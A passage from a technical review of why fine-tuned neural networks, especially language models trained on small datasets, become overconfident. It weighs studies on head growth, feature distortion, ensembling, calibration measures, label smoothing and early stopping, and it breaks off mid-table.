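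Evidence that the number of examples itself affects overconfidence is thinner than usually suggested. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trains a text classifier on subsets of one dataset. Calibration did not improve steadily with more data. ECE was highest with 10% of the rows (9.6%) and lowest with 20% (4.1%), while confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.8 points with 5% of the rows and by 6.6 points with all of them. However, the differences between sizes were about as large as those between random seeds, and the training procedure already corrected the probabilities using held-out rows, of which the smallest subset had only 14.

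Fine-tuning doesn't always produce overconfidence. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) fine-tunes language models to predict users' next "like" in Luxembourgish data. The 8-billion-weight model reached an ECE of 0.6%, lower than before fine-tuning, and the 3-billion-weight model reached 0.9%. The larger model's average confidence was 0.78 when it was right and 0.66 when it was wrong, so its logits had stayed small. One would expect this from a model that has learned how unpredictable the outcome is and hasn't memorised its training labels.

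### Growth in the head

The logit for a class is the dot product of the features with that class's row of weights in the head, plus a bias. It can grow because the head's weights get larger, or because the features get longer or line up better with that row. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, analysed the head's role in a two-stage method that first trains only the head (linear probing), then fine-tunes all the weights starting from that head.

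Their tool is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights near the starting point, which makes the effect of a training step easy to write down. With learning rate η, one step changes the logits f and the features φ of an input x by

Δf(x) = η Σᵢ [P(x, xᵢ) + V₀K(x, xᵢ)V₀ᵀ] δᵢ

Δφ(x) = η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)V₀ᵀ δᵢ

The sums run over the training examples xᵢ. The error δᵢ is the correct label, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, minus the predicted probabilities. P depends on how similar the pretrained features of x and xᵢ are, and is the only term in linear probing. K describes how a training step on xᵢ changes the features of x, and V₀ is the initial head.

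The head V₀ appears twice in the second part of Δf but only once in Δφ, so doubling it quadruples the change in logits that comes through the features but only doubles the change in the features. With a head twice as large, half the feature change therefore produces the same change in logits through the features. The error δᵢ is also smaller after linear probing, which reduces the feature change further.

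Linear probing produces a head with large weights for the same reason that logits grow in general. Once the features of most training examples point towards the head's weight row for the right class and away from the other rows, lengthening the rows lowers the loss. Full fine-tuning can also enlarge the logits by changing the features, but linear probing can change only the head, so all the growth happens there.

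Tomihari and Sato checked this on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by present standards. They report the head's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and the calibration error for both ways of training. A selection of their results:

| Target dataset | Training examples | Head norm, ordinary / two-stage | ECE, ordinary / two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 225 | 0.95 / 33.5 | 15.6% / 13.9% |
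| RTE | 2,241 | 0.81 / 28.6 | 21.2% / 21.7% |
| WiC | 5,400 | 0.80 / 32.5 | 25.9% / 29.5% |
| BoolQ | 8,484 | 0.80 / 12.7 | 13.6% / 18.9% |
| SST-2 | 60,614 | 0.72 / 109 | 4.6% / 5.7% |

The first part of the theory fits the results well. The head grew by a factor of 16 to 150, and the features moved much less in the second stage than in ordinary fine-tuning. On BoolQ, they moved an average distance of 2.3, compared with 22.3 in ordinary fine-tuning.

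Tomihari and Sato also conclude that a large head can harm calibration, but their results support only a modest version of this claim. On BoolQ, the two-stage model's ECE is 5 points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning. On RTE the two methods are almost level despite a 35-fold difference in the head, and on CB the model with the large head does slightly better. Ordinary fine-tuning reached an ECE of 21% on RTE with a head that had hardly changed, so its excess confidence must have come through the features, which separate cleanly by class after fine-tuning. A large head can produce large logits, but fine-tuned networks can become just as overconfident without one.

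Logit scale accounts for most of the calibration error on RTE, whatever makes the logits large. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number chosen on held-out data, reduced both models' calibration error to about 5%. It barely helped on CB, but Tomihari and Sato had only 25 examples for choosing that number and 57 for measuring the result. Their theory is also limited because it approximates fine-tuning as a single pass over the data in which the network behaves linearly.

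### Features that change for some inputs and not others

The best-known argument for leaving pretrained features unchanged concerns accuracy. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed that fine-tuning can spoil good features for inputs unlike the training data.

In a small example, each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has already found the right feature, x₁ + x₂, so only the head, a single number that should be 2, remains to be learned. In the target dataset, x₂ is always zero. Linear probing learns a head of 2, which gives the correct output for all inputs, including those with a nonzero x₂.

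Fine-tuning from a random head of, say, 0.5 adjusts the head and the feature together. With small steps, it ends at a head of 1.29 and a feature of 1.55x₁ + x₂. The training outputs are correct, since 1.29 × 1.55 ≈ 2. But the feature's weight on x₂ never changed, because x₂ was zero in every training example and the gradient for that weight was therefore zero. For an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model outputs 1.29 when the answer is 2. If fine-tuning had started from the linear-probing head, the training error would already have been zero, and neither the head nor the feature would have changed. This is the original argument for the two-stage recipe.

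Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for networks with two linear layers. If the pretrained features are good enough and the head starts with random weights, the fine-tuned model's error on sufficiently different inputs stays above a positive bound throughout training, so stopping early doesn't eliminate it.

Kumar and colleagues adapted image networks to six datasets and tested them on ten shifted ones. In one, the training pictures of bears show black bears and sloth bears, and the test pictures show brown bears and polar bears. On data like the training data, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and linear probing 82.9%. On the shifted data, fine-tuning fell to 59.3% and linear probing to 66.2%. The two-stage recipe beat both, with 85.7% and 68.9%. Even when they used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with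 67.1% for linear probing. Fine-tuning beat linear probing on two of the ten shifted datasets, both of which closely replicate the original data.

These accuracy figures don't establish that fine-tuning on small datasets causes overconfidence. Lost accuracy leads to overconfidence unless confidence falls by the same amount, and the figures don't measure confidence. The training sets were also large, with about 20,000 to over a million images. The theory does apply to small datasets, since a few hundred examples may not cover all the directions in which even ordinary new inputs vary. Kumar and colleagues also cite earlier work in which linear probing sometimes beat fine-tuning with very few examples, while fine-tuning won on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class. The retinal dataset is below that level for mild disease, with 16 photographs.

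He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, measured calibration itself, again with RoBERTa, which is pretrained to fill in masked words. With 15% of the words masked, as in pretraining, the model's ECE on seven collections of text was between 2.7% and 7.5%, and it stayed at about 10% or less even with half the words masked. They then fine-tuned the model to judge whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. Its ECE was 2.4% on new Quora pairs but 10.1% on pairs of sentences from Twitter. On Wikipedia passages, where the task makes no sense, its average confidence rose to nearly 100% after three passes over the training data.

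He and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. Their comparison is loose because filling in a word and comparing two questions are different tasks. On Quora text, the fine-tuned classifier's 2.4% is lower than the pretrained model's 4.2% on masked words. If forgetting did harm here, it did so only outside the training domain.

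A better test is to intervene. If lost features cause the overconfidence, keeping them should reduce it, and He and colleagues tried several ways of doing so:

- LoRA, and a related method that trains small extra layers inside the network, both of which leave the pretrained weights fixed.
- Decay towards the pretrained weights, which adds (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖² to the loss, where w₀ are the pretrained weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty.
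- Mixout, which at each training step replaces a random share of the weights (here 90%) with their pretrained values.
- Joint learning, which continues the masked-word task during fine-tuning, either on the text of the target dataset or on text from the pretraining corpus. In the second version, the pretrained model's own predictions serve as the targets.

The table gives ECE in the training domain and then in a shifted domain, for three tasks.

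| Method | Logical inference | Same meaning | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.2% / 4.1% | 2.4% / 10.1% | 1.4% / 8.8% |
| Small extra layers | 1.3% / 2.0% | 1.4% / 9.8% | 3.3% / 11.1% |
| LoRA | 1.3% / 1.7% | 1.1% / 8.6% | 5.1% / 4.4% |
| Decay towards pretrained weights | 1.7% / 0.9% | 1.3% / 8.0% | 1.3% / 8.2% |
| Mixout | 1.7% / 1.1% | 1.2% / 5.8% | 0.8% / 7.5% |
| Joint learning, target text | 0.7% / 1.3% | 0.6% / 6.5% | 0.9% / 7.6% |
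| Joint learning, pretraining text | 1.1% / 1.2% | 0.9% / 1.3% | 1.9% / 5.2% |

Preserving the features lowered the error in the shifted domain in 17 of the 18 comparisons, but the size of the reduction varied widely. On the Twitter pairs, joint learning with pretraining text removed nearly all the error, while LoRA removed little. As He and colleagues gave more weight to the masked-word task, the features stayed closer to the pretrained ones and the ECE fell, until the model began to lose accuracy on its main task.

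This is good evidence that holding a model close to its pretrained state helps calibration under shift, but weaker evidence that the features are the reason, because the same methods also restrain the logits. Joint learning included a penalty on the size of the features, whose effect He and colleagues liken to temperature scaling. They also tuned the joint-learning settings with validation data from the shifted domain, but chose LoRA's learning rate by accuracy in the training domain. The three training sets had between 73,547 and 549,368 examples, so these results don't show what happens with a few hundred.

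Tomihari and Sato's two-stage results count against the feature explanation within the training domain. On BoolQ, the two-stage recipe kept the features about ten times closer to the pretrained ones than ordinary fine-tuning did, yet its ECE was higher. Preserving the features is therefore not enough to preserve calibration if the logits can still grow through the head.

More recent tests on larger language models are also mixed. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) has models state their confidence from 0 to 100 on TruthfulQA and reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where correct answers count as 1 and wrong ones as 0. In one of its settings, standard fine-tuning worsened the score by 14.7 points, while a method designed to reduce forgetting worsened it by 9.1, a little over a third less. The Brier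 score also reflects accuracy, so part of this difference may come from better answers.

*The Magic Correlations* (2026) finds that the pattern of correlation between a model's confidence and its accuracy largely persists from pretraining through fine-tuning. This fits logit growth, because a correlation doesn't change when all confidences rise by the same amount. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning scrambles what the model learned about its own uncertainty.

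### One setting of the weights out of many

Even with intact features and logits that haven't grown too large, a single fitted model could be overconfident, because its predictions don't account for other models that fit the data equally well.

In the retinal head, each grade has a row of 1,024 weights, but the features of the 329 training photographs span at most 329 directions. The row can therefore change in at least 695 directions without altering any training logit. Without a penalty on the weights, gradient descent never moves the row in these directions, so its components there keep their initial values. A new photograph's features will usually have some component in these directions, so its logits will depend partly on components of the weights that the training data don't constrain.

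A Bayesian posterior keeps the prior's full width in directions that the training examples don't constrain. Suppose the fitted model gives a new patient a margin of 5, and so a confidence of 0.993. If settings that fit equally well give margins normally distributed around 5 with a standard deviation of 5, the probability averaged over those settings is only about 0.83. If the prior and the model are right, this averaged forecast is calibrated over the problems that the prior describes. The single setting that fine-tuning returns has no such guarantee.

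Averaging helps only where the settings favor different answers. Two models that favor the same answer with margins of 5 and 10 still have an average confidence above 0.99. More data of the right kind leaves fewer ways for the settings to disagree, so this explanation depends most directly on having few examples.

Few studies test this cause separately from the others. The most useful numbers come from Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3 and combined their predictions as a baseline for their own method. ECE fell from 20.5% to 14.8% on WinoGrande, with 580 examples, and from 11.2% to 6.0% on OpenBookQA, with 4,452. On the other three datasets, it fell by about 3 to 5 percentage points.

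The earlier yes/no classifier, with 75% accuracy and a confidence of 0.993, has an ECE of 0.24. If three such classifiers made their mistakes independently, they would all agree on 44% of cases and be right on 96% of those. On the rest, averaging their probabilities would lower the confidence to 0.66, with an accuracy of 75%. The ECE of the combination would be 0.06. WinoGrande questions also have two options, and the single model there had similar accuracy and confidence, but combining three models removed only about a quarter of its calibration error. Part of that reduction came from better answers, since accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.3%.

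The three models must therefore have made many of the same mistakes with high confidence. One possible reason is that logit growth affected all of them, and averaging can't lower confidence where they agree. Another is that three runs from the same pretrained weights cover only a small part of the posterior, and a wider range of weight settings would have produced more disagreement. The experiment can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, so it shows that discarded alternatives contribute to overconfidence on small datasets, but not how much.

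## How often fine-tuning worsens calibration

The direct way to test whether fine-tuning worsens calibration is to measure the same model on the same task before and after. This requires a pretrained model that can already attempt the task. A language model can answer multiple-choice questions without fine-tuning, but an image network with a new, untrained head can't grade retinal images. The before-and-after evidence therefore comes mostly from language models, and it is mixed. Stated probabilities often become less well calibrated, especially after many passes over a small dataset. The ranking of answers by confidence gets worse less often, and sometimes improves.

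### Ranking answers by confidence

*Confident in a Confidence Score* covers the most models and tasks. The researchers fine-tuned six language models, the largest with 14 billion weights, on translation from English to Afrikaans, questions about a text passage (SQuAD) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). Each task had 7,000 to 10,000 training examples. Twelve confidence scores for each model and task gave 216 configurations. Calibration, as the paper uses the term, worsened in 112 of them (43 significantly) and improved in 104 (47 significantly).

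The word has a different meaning here. A translation isn't simply right or wrong, and the average log-probability of its tokens isn't a chance of being right, so ECE doesn't apply. The researchers use the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures whether more confident outputs tend to be better. Imagine discarding outputs one at a time, starting with the least confident, and tracking the average quality of those that remain. PRR compares the area A under this curve with the areas for a random order and a perfect one:

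PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance.

Suppose a model gives four answers with confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and they are wrong, right, wrong and right. If we remove the answers one at a time, least confident first, the accuracy of those remaining starts at 0.50, then becomes 0.67, 0.50 and 1.00. Removing both wrong answers first, which is the perfect order, would give 0.50, 0.67, 1.00 and 1.00. Removing answers at random would give an average of 0.50 at each step. The gains over random add up to 0.67 for the model and 1.17 for the perfect order, so the PRR is 0.67/1.17, or 0.57.

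If the four confidences were 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, the PRR would still be 0.57, even though the model is right only half the time. PRR therefore can't detect the most common form of overconfidence after fine-tuning, in which logits grow without changing the order of the answers.

The near-even split between 112 and 104 is also partly an artefact of the scores' opposite signs. Some of the twelve scores, such as average token log-probability, rise with confidence, while others, such as average token entropy, rise with uncertainty. According to the paper's appendix, the scores keep these signs. When a model's ranking improves, the PRR of log-probability goes up and the PRR of entropy goes down, and the totals appear to include that drop as a deterioration.

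Between the first training pass and the end of training, the PRR of log-probability rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model and task, and the PRR of entropy fell in 14 of 18. Across both measures, the raw signs give 19 improvements and 17 deteriorations. Reversing the sign of entropy changes the count to 29 improvements and 7 deteriorations.

An earlier version of the study used four of the models, measured rank correlation instead of PRR, and gave entropy the same direction as log-probability. It found 96 improvements and 48 deteriorations, but only 8 of the improvements and 2 of the deteriorations were significant. Some of the improvements mean little because a third of the comparisons are on the mathematics problems, where there was no ranking for fine-tuning to worsen. The correlations there were exactly zero before fine-tuning, as happens when every answer gets the same mark.

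In the earlier version, log-probability became a worse guide to quality on the passage questions for three of the four models, but for none of them on translation or mathematics. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the correlation between log-probability and quality fell by 0.34 on passage questions but rose by 0.12 on translation and by 0.27 on mathematics.

Fine-tuning probably improved the ranking more often than it harmed it. The researchers stopped training once the validation score had not improved for two passes, so the results provide little evidence about models that train for longer.

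### Overconfident and underconfident scores

The researchers also looked at how individual answers changed between the first pass and the end of training. They call an answer relatively overconfident if its confidence rose while its quality fell, and relatively underconfident if the reverse happened. With log-probability as the score, overconfident changes outnumbered underconfident ones in 8 of 12 combinations of model and task. The most extreme case was Llama on passage questions, with 51% overconfident changes and 12% underconfident ones.

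Training with cross-entropy raises the probabilities of the target tokens, which tends to raise this score on most outputs. The researchers also found small positive correlations on some tasks between an input's similarity to the training data and the model's confidence, so a familiar-looking question can get a confident answer whether or not the answer is good. Flan-T5, an older and smaller model, instead became underconfident on all three tasks, and on translation 80% of its changes were toward underconfidence.

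Consistency-based scores tended towards underconfidence. One of them generates an answer three times with random parts of the network switched off, then measures how much the wording differs. Underconfident changes outnumbered overconfident ones in 14 of 18 combinations. A plausible reason is that cross-entropy doesn't directly reward agreement between such answers. The average level of disagreement hardly changed from pass to pass, so confidence often didn't rise when the answers improved. The sign problem may affect this result too, because a high score here means low confidence. If the researchers didn't reverse it, some of the "underconfident" changes are cases where agreement and quality rose together.

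In a smaller experiment with questions from TruthfulQA, log-probability became better at separating right answers from wrong ones after fine-tuning in three of four models. It became worse only in Llama, where the AUC fell from 0.532 to 0.465. In one atypical case, a model was asked whether lightning ever strikes twice in the same place. It correctly answered yes with a confidence of 0.39 before fine-tuning, but answered no with a confidence of 0.70 afterward.

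### Probabilities before and after on six datasets

NLL does depend on the stated probabilities. Samplawski and colleagues report it before and after LoRA fine-tuning of Qwen3 models on six datasets. Three contain only text: WinoGrande (choosing which of two names fills a blank), ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and Circuit Logic (working out the output of a logical circuit). Three include images: SLAKE (yes/no questions about medical scans), MathVerse (math problems with diagrams) and SymbolicRegressionQA (matching a plotted curve to one of four formulas).

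Their default was 5,000 training steps of four examples each, regardless of dataset size, so the models went through the small datasets many more times than the large ones. The last column below divides NLL by the error rate. This ratio is an upper limit on the model's average loss on a wrong answer. For a confident model it is also a rough estimate of that average, because such a model has little loss on its right answers.

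| Dataset | Training examples | Passes | Accuracy, before → after | NLL, before → after | NLL / error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 640 | 31 | 0.511 → 0.760 | 1.656 → 2.614 | 3.4 → 10.9 |
| MathVerse | 1,465 | 14 | 0.502 → 0.513 | 1.749 → 4.757 | 3.5 → 9.8 |
| SLAKE | 1,681 | 12 | 0.789 → 0.892 | 0.778 → 0.980 | 3.7 → 9.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 18 | 0.912 → 0.918 | 0.947 → 0.833 | 10.8 → 10.2 |
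| Circuit Logic | 10,000 | 2 | 0.387 → 0.842 | 2.007 → 0.294 | 3.3 → 1.9 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA | 10,000 | 2 | 0.673 → 0.966 | 1.918 → 0.092 | 5.9 → 2.7 |

After fine-tuning, negative log-likelihood (NLL) rose on three datasets and fell on three. On WinoGrande it rose even though accuracy improved by 25 points. Fine-tuning halved the number of wrong answers, but each remaining one added about three times as much to the NLL. An NLL of 10 on a single question means the model gave the true answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

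Several of the pretrained models were poorly calibrated before fine-tuning. On questions with two options, calibrated forecasts can't have an average NLL above 0.69, the value for a coin flip. The starting values on WinoGrande, SLAKE and Circuit Logic are all higher. On Circuit Logic the pretrained model did worse than guessing, possibly because it handled the task's format poorly. The image models were also instruction-tuned versions, which are often overconfident. The large drop in NLL on Circuit Logic therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning would preserve calibration in a model that was well calibrated beforehand.

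Samplawski and colleagues sort the datasets by headroom, meaning how much fine-tuning raises accuracy. Headroom doesn't predict how NLL changes. Fine-tuning raised accuracy substantially on WinoGrande but worsened NLL, while on ARC-Challenge it barely raised accuracy and slightly improved NLL.

The last column suggests a different explanation, although the benchmark doesn't test it. On the four datasets with fewer than 2,000 examples, the figure ends up between 9 and 11 regardless of where it started. On the two with 10,000 examples, it ends up below 3. The only reason ARC-Challenge isn't in the group that got worse is that its pretrained model was already this confident in its mistakes. Growing logits would produce this pattern, since 12 to 31 passes over the small datasets leave plenty of time for logits to grow after the model has fitted the training labels, while two passes over the larger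 ones don't.

But programs generated the two large datasets from exact rules, unlike the others, so a model that learns the rules makes few mistakes and has little noise to memorise. Six datasets aren't enough to separate the effect of the rules from that of size or the number of passes.

### Amount of data and length of training

WinoGrande allows a cleaner comparison because its training sets come in several sizes, each contained in the next larger one, and all share the same test questions. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model on four of these sets. As before, accuracy plus ECE gives the average confidence, or at least an upper limit on it.

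| Training examples | Passes | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 125 | 71.7% | 26.4% | 98.1% |
| 640 | 31 | 76.0% | 22.7% | 98.7% |
| 2,558 | 8 | 81.3% | 17.0% | 98.3% |
| 10,234 | 2 | 85.9% | 5.3% | 91.2% |

As the training set grows from 160 to 2,558 examples, ECE falls by 9.4 points, almost exactly as much as accuracy rises, and the implied confidence stays at about 98%. Implied confidence drops only in the last row, where the model saw each example about twice.

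Smaller models show the same drop. With 640 examples, ECE was 40% for the model with 0.6 billion weights, 38% for 1.7 billion and 27% for 4 billion. With 10,234 examples, all three were between 7% and 9%.

These results are stronger evidence than the comparison of two WinoGrande training-set sizes in the earlier study of Llama 3, but they don't show that more data alone restores calibration. The number of training steps was fixed, so more examples always meant fewer passes over the data. Separating the two effects would require also training on 640 examples for two passes and on 10,234 examples for 31 passes.

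The earlier version of *Confident in a Confidence Score* made part of this comparison for ranking, using training sets of 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples. Training set size made a significant difference in 13 of 144 configurations when the number of passes over the data was fixed, and in 5 when the number of steps was fixed at 2,500. This suggests that some of the apparent effect of more data comes from longer training, though with only three random seeds per setting the study would have missed small differences.

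In the later version, one additional pass lowered the PRR of some scores by as much as 0.29. Someone who chooses when to stop based on accuracy alone could therefore end up with a much worse ranking than the previous pass would have given.

### Image networks

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, studied image networks after adaptation. They first tested six networks on ImageNet. Three recent ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) were underconfident. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer (ViT) had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 3.8%.

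All three recent networks were pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the standard one, so fine-tuning doesn't always produce overconfidence, at least when the target dataset is enormous. But ViT went through the same two stages, so they can't explain the underconfidence on their own. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, the scale of pretraining, and heavier data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes, but they didn't test these separately.

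Underconfidence can make a model look more robust than it is. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the recent networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in both groups, but in the recent networks this offset some of the initial underconfidence, so their ECE improved even though they made more mistakes.

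Hekler and colleagues then adapted four of the networks to medical images:

- 780 breast ultrasound images, classified as benign or malignant.
- 5,586 chest X-rays of children, with or without pneumonia.
- 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, in seven classes.
- 109,309 cross-sectional scans of the retina, in four classes.

They first trained a linear probe and then fine-tuned the whole network, with smaller steps in the early layers. They chose the training settings for accuracy alone.

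On all four datasets, the convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were better calibrated than the transformers (ViT and BEiT). A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, whereas a transformer cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate. Hekler and colleagues suggest that filters suit the fine local patterns in medical images, but they didn't test this. The convolutional networks were also more accurate, and a model with fewer errors has less room to be overconfident, so some of their advantage in calibration may reflect better accuracy.

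Fine-tuning also removed the unusual behaviour under distribution shift. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin photographs with noise, blur and similar defects, ECE rose along with the error rate in every network, including the recent ones. BEiT's ECE rose least, but ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE overall.

ConvNeXt was therefore poorly calibrated on ImageNet but comparatively well calibrated on the medical datasets. Because these results come from different tasks, they can't show whether adaptation improved or harmed the network. They do show that a pretrained network's published ECE is a poor predictor of its calibration on a new task.

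### When to expect a loss

None of these studies gives a general rate at which fine-tuning worsens calibration, because the researchers chose the models, tasks and scores, and many of the 216 configurations are near-duplicates. But the results do suggest when fine-tuning is more likely to worsen calibration.

Fine-tuning is most likely to worsen a model's stated probabilities when it makes many passes over a few hundred or a few thousand examples and the model still gets a large share of new cases wrong. At the benchmark's default of 5,000 steps of four examples each, a model would train on each of the 329 retinal photographs about 61 times. With around 10,000 examples and only one or two passes, NLL is more likely to fall, particularly if the pretrained model did poorly on the task.

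Whether a loss of calibration matters depends on how people use the model. A clinic that sends an expert the tenth of cases where the model is least confident needs only a good ranking, which fine-tuning may well have improved, but a doctor who reads "99%" as a 1% risk of error needs that probability to be accurate. After fine-tuning on 640 WinoGrande examples, the 8-billion-parameter model was about 99% confident on average but wrong on 24% of the test questions.

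## Training methods that limit overconfidence

Ordinary fine-tuning on a small dataset tends to push confidence close to 1, regardless of how accurate the model is. One remedy is to change the training labels, the loss or the length of training so that confidence stops rising sooner. This still produces a single network, which runs as fast as an ordinary one.

### Label smoothing

Ordinary training gives the correct class a target of 1 and every other class a target of 0. Label smoothing takes a small share ε of the target and spreads it evenly over all K classes. The correct class then has a target of 1 − ε + ε/K, and each of the others has ε/K. With four classes and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.925 and 0.025.

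Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the targets, so the best-fitting confidence is 0.925. Softmax turns a gap of z between two logits into a probability ratio of exp(z). The ratio here is 0.925/0.025 = 37, so the gap stops growing at ln 37 = 3.6. If the three wrong classes share one logit and the correct class is z above it, the loss on a training example is

loss = ln(1 + 3 exp(−z)) + 0.075z

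Without smoothing, the 0.075z term disappears and the loss keeps falling as z grows. This term has the same form as the 0.25z in the test NLL of the yes/no classifier that was wrong on a quarter of new cases. Smoothing therefore makes training behave as if 7.5% of the labels were wrong, whatever the real error rate on new cases. The confidence of a model that fits these targets is about right if its accuracy is 92.5%, but too high if its accuracy is 80% and too low if it is 98%.

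Results from Xie and colleagues match this closely. They fine-tuned Llama 3 with LoRA on four-option science questions and used ε = 0.05 for smoothing, which puts the ceiling at 96.25%. With ordinary training, accuracy plus ECE was about 99% or more on all three datasets. With smoothing, the sum was between 95% and 96%, although accuracy ranged from 80% to 93%. Smoothing lowered ECE from 6.4% to 3.2% on SciQ, where accuracy was 93%, but only from 17.2% to 15.2% on the harder ARC-Challenge.

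### Smoothing during instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a base model on example instructions and responses. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) compares released base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and finds the tuned versions visibly overconfident. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) shows the same change in every language it covers.

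Huang and colleagues then tuned three base models on three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing of 0.1. They used only supervised training, without the kind of preference training that harmed calibration in the Mistral comparison. The table gives ECE on MMLU, without and then with smoothing.

| Instruction dataset | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13.4% → 9.4% | 11.3% → 7.3% | 34.3% → 12.5% |
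| Tulu 3 | 9.6% → 2.8% | 5.0% → 1.2% | 34.1% → 2.0% |
| OpenHermes | 7.1% → 1.4% | 3.8% → 1.6% | 35.3% → 1.6% |

Smoothing also lowered ECE on the two other test sets, and it never changed accuracy by more than about one point. (Two models have identical figures on one test set, which looks like a copying error.) The benefit depends on the instruction data. After tuning on Alpaca, smoothing removed only about a third of the calibration error in the two larger models.

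Smoothing also helped smaller models less. Among Llama 3 models tuned on the same data, it clearly helped the one with 8 billion weights but did much less for those with 3 billion and 1 billion. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the dimensions of the head, which computes a logit for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary from D features, where D is the hidden size. If the head's weights and the features are bounded, the length of the logit vector is at most ρ√D for some constant ρ, which limits how concentrated the predictions can be. The lowest possible entropy is roughly proportional to V·exp(−ρ√D), so it rises with vocabulary size and falls quickly as the hidden size grows.

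The larger the vocabulary, the larger the logit gap a confident prediction needs. To give one class a probability of 0.9 when the others share the rest equally, its logit must be 3.3 above theirs with four classes, but 14.7 above with 256,000. A model with a small hidden size may be unable to produce such a large gap. It then can't become very overconfident, so label smoothing, which only pulls predictions towards uniform, has little to correct.

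Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit this account well. It has a hidden size of only 2,304 and a vocabulary of 256,000, yet its ECE without smoothing was the worst of the three, and smoothing helped it most. Huang and colleagues say that Gemma 2 becomes overconfident more easily because it squeezes logits into a fixed range. But squeezing makes large logits smaller, which should make overconfidence harder. The bound also compares models at the same ρ, but training can produce a different ρ in each.

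Smoothing can take a lot of memory with large vocabularies because the loss involves every logit instead of mainly the correct one. A standard implementation used 28,000 MB to compute the loss and its gradients for 8,192 tokens on Gemma 2 2B. Huang and colleagues wrote a faster one that uses 1,164 MB.

### Stopping early

A simpler approach is to stop training before the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy. Xie and colleagues tracked confidence and accuracy in two image networks and Llama 3. In all three, ECE reached its minimum early and then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. On SciQ, continued fine-tuning raised Llama 3's accuracy from 93.0% to 93.4% and its ECE from 2.8% to 6.3%. The trade-off was less clear for Qwen3 8B, whose accuracy rose from 95.3% to 96.7% while its ECE rose only from 2.4% to 3.1%.

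The usual rule is to stop training when the loss on held-out validation data is lowest. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is a compromise by splitting the loss into two parts. Calibration error is how much the best re-mapping of the forecasts would lower the loss, and refinement error is the loss that would remain. If events forecast at 0.7 happen 60% of the time, their loss of 0.696 consists of 0.023 calibration error and 0.673 refinement error.

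The two parts of the loss reach their minimum at different times. A network may already be overconfident while it is still getting better at telling the classes apart, so the point with the lowest total loss is best for neither. Berta and colleagues suggest choosing the training pass with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, then correcting that model's confidence. This improved the final loss on most of their larger datasets, but the results were noisier on small ones. They also trained their networks from scratch rather than fine-tuning them.

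### Using an early model as a reference

Xie and colleagues try to keep both the calibration of the early model and the accuracy of the later one. Their method, EUA-Cal, freezes a copy of the early model, called the anchor, and continues training with two penalties:

loss = cross-entropy + a·KL(p_early ‖ p) + b·KL(q ‖ p)

Here p is the current prediction for a training example and p_early is the anchor's prediction. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The weights a and b are between 0.1 and 0.3.

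The distribution q comes from the anchor's features. For each class, the method averages the features of its training examples, giving more weight to those where the anchor assigned a high probability to the true class. This average is the class's prototype. An example's q then depends on how closely its own features point in the direction of each prototype:

q_k ∝ exp(cos(h, μ_k)/τ)

where h is the example's feature vector in the anchor, μ_k is the prototype of class k, and τ sets how sharp the distribution is. An example halfway between two prototypes gets a divided q.

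Up to a constant, the whole loss equals (1 + a + b) times the cross-entropy against a softened label:

target = (label + a·p_early + b·q) / (1 + a + b)

EUA-Cal is therefore a form of label smoothing in which the amount of smoothing varies by example. With a = b = 0.2, the correct answer's target is 0.99 if p_early and q both assign it a probability of 0.98, and 0.83 if both assign it 0.4. Ordinary label smoothing would use the same target for both.

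The table shows ECE for Llama 3 with each part of the method.

| Training | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.2% | 6.5% | 6.4% |
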